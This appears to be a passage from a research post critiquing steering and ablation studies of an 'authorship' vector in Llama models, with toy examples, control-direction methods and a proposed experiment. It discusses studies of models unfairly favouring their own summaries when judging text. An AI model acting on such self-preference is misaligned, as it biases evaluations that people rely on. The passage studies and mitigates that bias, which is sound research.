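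Perplexity explained little of the chat model's behavior. On SAD, choosing the more predictable text would have been right 99 percent of the time, but the model was right only 65.8 percent of the time. Across the four comparisons with human text, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's choices was between −0.04 and 0.06. This is good evidence against a simple rule based on perplexity, but it doesn't rule out every use of predictability. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* pushed Llama 3.1 70B's activations along a direction associated with entropy at every token position. The probability that the model claimed a summary as its own then ranged from about 0.05 to 0.99, whether the model or a human had written it. However, no single probe for entropy or surprise had a correlation above about 0.6 with the model's claims.

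The XSUM results are perhaps the best evidence against a pure style account. These summaries are single sentences of 20 to 30 words. Llama was right 40.6 percent of the time when given only the summary, significantly below chance, and 61.0 percent of the time when also given the article and instructions. The style of the sentence was the same in both tests, so the model must have used the sentence's relation to the context, such as which facts the writer chose to include. It could have relied on knowledge of what Llama would choose, or of what any assistant would choose.

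Finally, in the chat model, the correlation at the last token between an activation's score along the vector and the probability of claiming authorship rose steeply from layer 14 to layer 16 and then stayed high. This pattern was absent in the base model, and also in the chat model when the prompt had no role markers. It fits a process in which early layers register the style of the text and middle layers turn that into a decision about authorship. But the vector came from the chat model's own correct answers, so a strong correlation with those answers is expected. A base model might also use a different direction, which this vector would miss.

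The link was much weaker on the text itself. For Llama's own texts in SAD, a text's average score along the vector correlated at 0.108 with the probability that Llama claimed it. For human texts, the score's correlation with denying authorship was −0.125. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores explain 1 to 2 percent of the variation in the answers.

### What steering and ablation can show

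Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations, and ablation projects the vector out of them. Let h be the activation, v the vector, and g a list of how strongly each number in the activation affects the preference for answering "me". To a first approximation, the effects on that preference are:

- steering by α: α(g · v)
- ablation: −(h · v)(g · v)

Both effects depend on how far v overlaps with what the later layers use. Neither depends on what v encodes.

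In a toy model, the first number in the activation measures assistant style and the second measures the decision to answer "me". Later layers use only the second number, so g = (0, 1). A researcher extracts the mixed vector v = (0.6, 0.8). A human text has the activation (−1, −1), so the model denies writing it. Adding 2v changes the activation to (0.2, 0.6), and the model now claims to have written the text. One of the model's own texts has the activation (2, 1), so the model claims to have written it. Projecting out v leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the model now denies writing it.

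Both interventions work perfectly, although style has no effect on the answer at this layer. Ablation also makes the decision look more important than it is. Removing only the second number would have left the answer undecided, but projecting out v turned it into a denial, because the text's high style score increased the amount subtracted.

In Llama, Ackerman and Panickssery found that steering worked best at layers 14 to 16. Adding a moderate multiple of the vector made the model claim authorship of essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship, regardless of who wrote the text. They also asked the model an unrelated question, whether something was a person's name. At layer 16, adding the vector had no effect on these answers and subtracting it had a modest one, so the vector isn't just a direction for agreement.

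Some other effects had nothing to do with recognizing text. For example, after steering, Llama answered that it was Optimus Prime, which the prompt described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla. The vector must therefore carry something like a general tendency to answer "I am". This is evidence for a large d, and perhaps for a concept of self, but not for r or s.

Zhou and colleagues point out that this kind of steering doesn't improve self-recognition, because it changes the model's claims of authorship regardless of who wrote the text. In signal detection terms, adding the same vector to every activation mainly shifts the model's bias. To show that the vector is connected to recognition, an experiment has to change how well the model tells its own texts from those of others.

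The ablation result has the same limitation. Projecting the layer-16 vector out of the last token reduced Llama's claims of authorship from about 50 percent to under 30 percent on three datasets, regardless of the true author. It did not affect the unrelated tasks or the base model, and ablation at later layers had no effect. The chat model's answer therefore depends on this direction at around layer 16. But a drop for all texts could be a change in bias, so comparing d-prime before and after ablation would be more relevant.

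Setting a component to zero can cause such a shift. Suppose Llama's own texts average 1.2 along the vector and human texts average 0.8. Ablation lowers both averages to zero, and Llama claims authorship of both kinds of text less often. Replacing each text's component with the overall average of 1.0 would instead lower the average for Llama's texts and raise it for human texts, which removes the difference between authors without a general push towards "someone else". When Li and colleagues edited the self-index, they avoided this problem by swapping in coordinates from the same text in another role.

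Ackerman and Panickssery also intervened on the text being judged, without changing the last token. Adding the vector to every token of a text, which they call coloring, made Llama more likely to say it had written the text, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. In paired tests, coloring could change which of the two texts Llama chose as its own. This shows that the answer can depend on information added to the text, but that information might be either that the text sounds like an assistant or that Llama wrote it.

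Removing the vector from the text's tokens had little effect. The model became less confident in the right answer on 52.9 to 58.1 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean no effect, and one of the four results was not statistically significant. The researchers had not expected Llama to depend on this one direction to perceive its style, but the contrast still suggests that the vector matters much more for giving the answer than for reading the text.

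### Controls for the direction

The controls in the Llama study mostly varied the task. A researcher should also vary the direction, to test whether a push of the same size along another vector would have as large an effect. For each test, Laubrock used 100 control directions, of which 50 were random directions within the space where the activations vary most and 50 were differences between random halves of the texts in each class. A direction that has a larger effect than all 100 controls has a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. Laubrock also reported how many of the steered activations stayed within the range of ordinary texts, since a model's response to activations outside its normal range may mean little.

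A test that finds no effect needs a positive control, meaning an intervention that should work. Laubrock used the direction along which the model's own answers varied. If pushing along that direction changes nothing, we can't conclude anything about other directions from the experiment. In the hotel review tests, the direction separating genuine from fake reviews never moved the answers more than the control directions did, although probes could easily distinguish the two.

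The Llama 3 vector resembles this positive control because Ackerman and Panickssery also built it from texts sorted by the model's answers. A vector built this way should change the answers, so its success in doing so is weak evidence that the model was using a representation of authorship.

The direction that best separates two classes is often a poor one for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to change which of two conflicting instructions a Llama 3.1 model followed. The best-separating direction raised the score for the intended outcome from 0.132 to only 0.156, while an average of four separate probes raised it to 0.530. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large effect on later layers. This lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent and made them much better at steering. An authorship probe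 could be very accurate and still fail to steer, so a failed steering test should not count as proof that the model lacks the information.

Later work on self-preference shows that a vector can correct a model's bias and also overturn its sound judgments. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of contrast to stop Llama 3.1 8B from unfairly favoring its own news summaries over GPT-3.5's. Three models from other companies judged which summary was better. The best vectors reversed 97 percent of the unfair choices, but the two made by averaging activations also reversed 87 and 93 percent of the choices in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary. Those two seem to have pushed the model away from its own summary whether or not it was the better one.

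### From assistant style to "me"

The evidence fits a simple account, close to Ackerman and Panickssery's own. In this account, Llama's early layers detect that a text sounds like an assistant. By layer 16, the chat model has turned this into a decision to claim the text as its own. The vector contains parts of both steps. This explains why the base model responds to the texts without answering correctly, why cheerful texts score highest, and why Llama confuses its own writing with other assistants'.

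It also fits the later finding that Llama 3.1 70B denies writing its own summaries when they are in the voice of a persona far from the Assistant. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. notes that the earlier study ruled out some stylistic cues but didn't establish how the model identifies its own text.

The account is probably incomplete. The XSUM result suggests that Llama's recognition also depends on what a summary includes, and the same may be true of other models that judge text. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced models' preference for their own answers. When they tried to neutralize differences in style more completely, the preference came back. They conclude that recognition and self-preference can operate at many levels of meaning. Once the style is similar, a model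 may rely on content instead, though its preference could also reflect the quality of the answers rather than recognition.

Nothing in the study requires a signal specific to Llama 3, since its strongest results all come from comparisons with human text.

### The missing test

A direct test would remove style before computing the vector, and compare Llama with other assistants:

1. Have Llama and at least two other assistants do the same tasks in several styles, including a cheerful conversational one and a dry technical one. Trim all texts to the same length.
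2. Estimate the style directions separately within each author's texts, using a prompt that doesn't ask about authorship.
3. Record the activations again with the authorship question, and project out the style directions.
4. Compute a new vector from Llama's texts minus the other assistants' texts, including the ones Llama misjudged.
5. Test on held-out sources whether the vector separates the authors. Then test whether ablating it lowers Llama's d-prime at recognizing its own text, compared with directions estimated from shuffled author labels.

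The prompt in step 2 matters because Llama seems more likely to label cheerful texts as its own. If Llama were answering the authorship question, the difference between cheerful and dry texts at the last token would include some of d, and projecting that difference out would remove part of the decision along with the style. However, the activations may represent style differently when the question changes. A style probe on the activations from step 3, restricted to texts by one author that received the same answer, would show whether much style remains.

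Using assistants as the contrast cancels r, and the projection should remove most of the stylistic part of s − o. If the new vector still separated the authors and ablating it made Llama worse at recognizing its texts, that would be good evidence that Llama uses something specific to its own writing beyond the measured styles. If the vector also made Llama claim to be Optimus Prime, it would still contain some of d.

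As of December 2026, no published replication appears to include this test. Zhou and colleagues compared models with other assistants but did not remove style. Barzdukas and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as their only comparison model and sorted their examples by whether Llama's choice was biased, which again mixes the decision into the vector.

Llama 3 8B may also be the wrong model for the test. It could barely distinguish its own writing from other assistants' once the texts had equal lengths, so a null result would be likely whatever the vector represents. The result would be much more informative with a model that can make this distinction before the projection, or with a planted signal.
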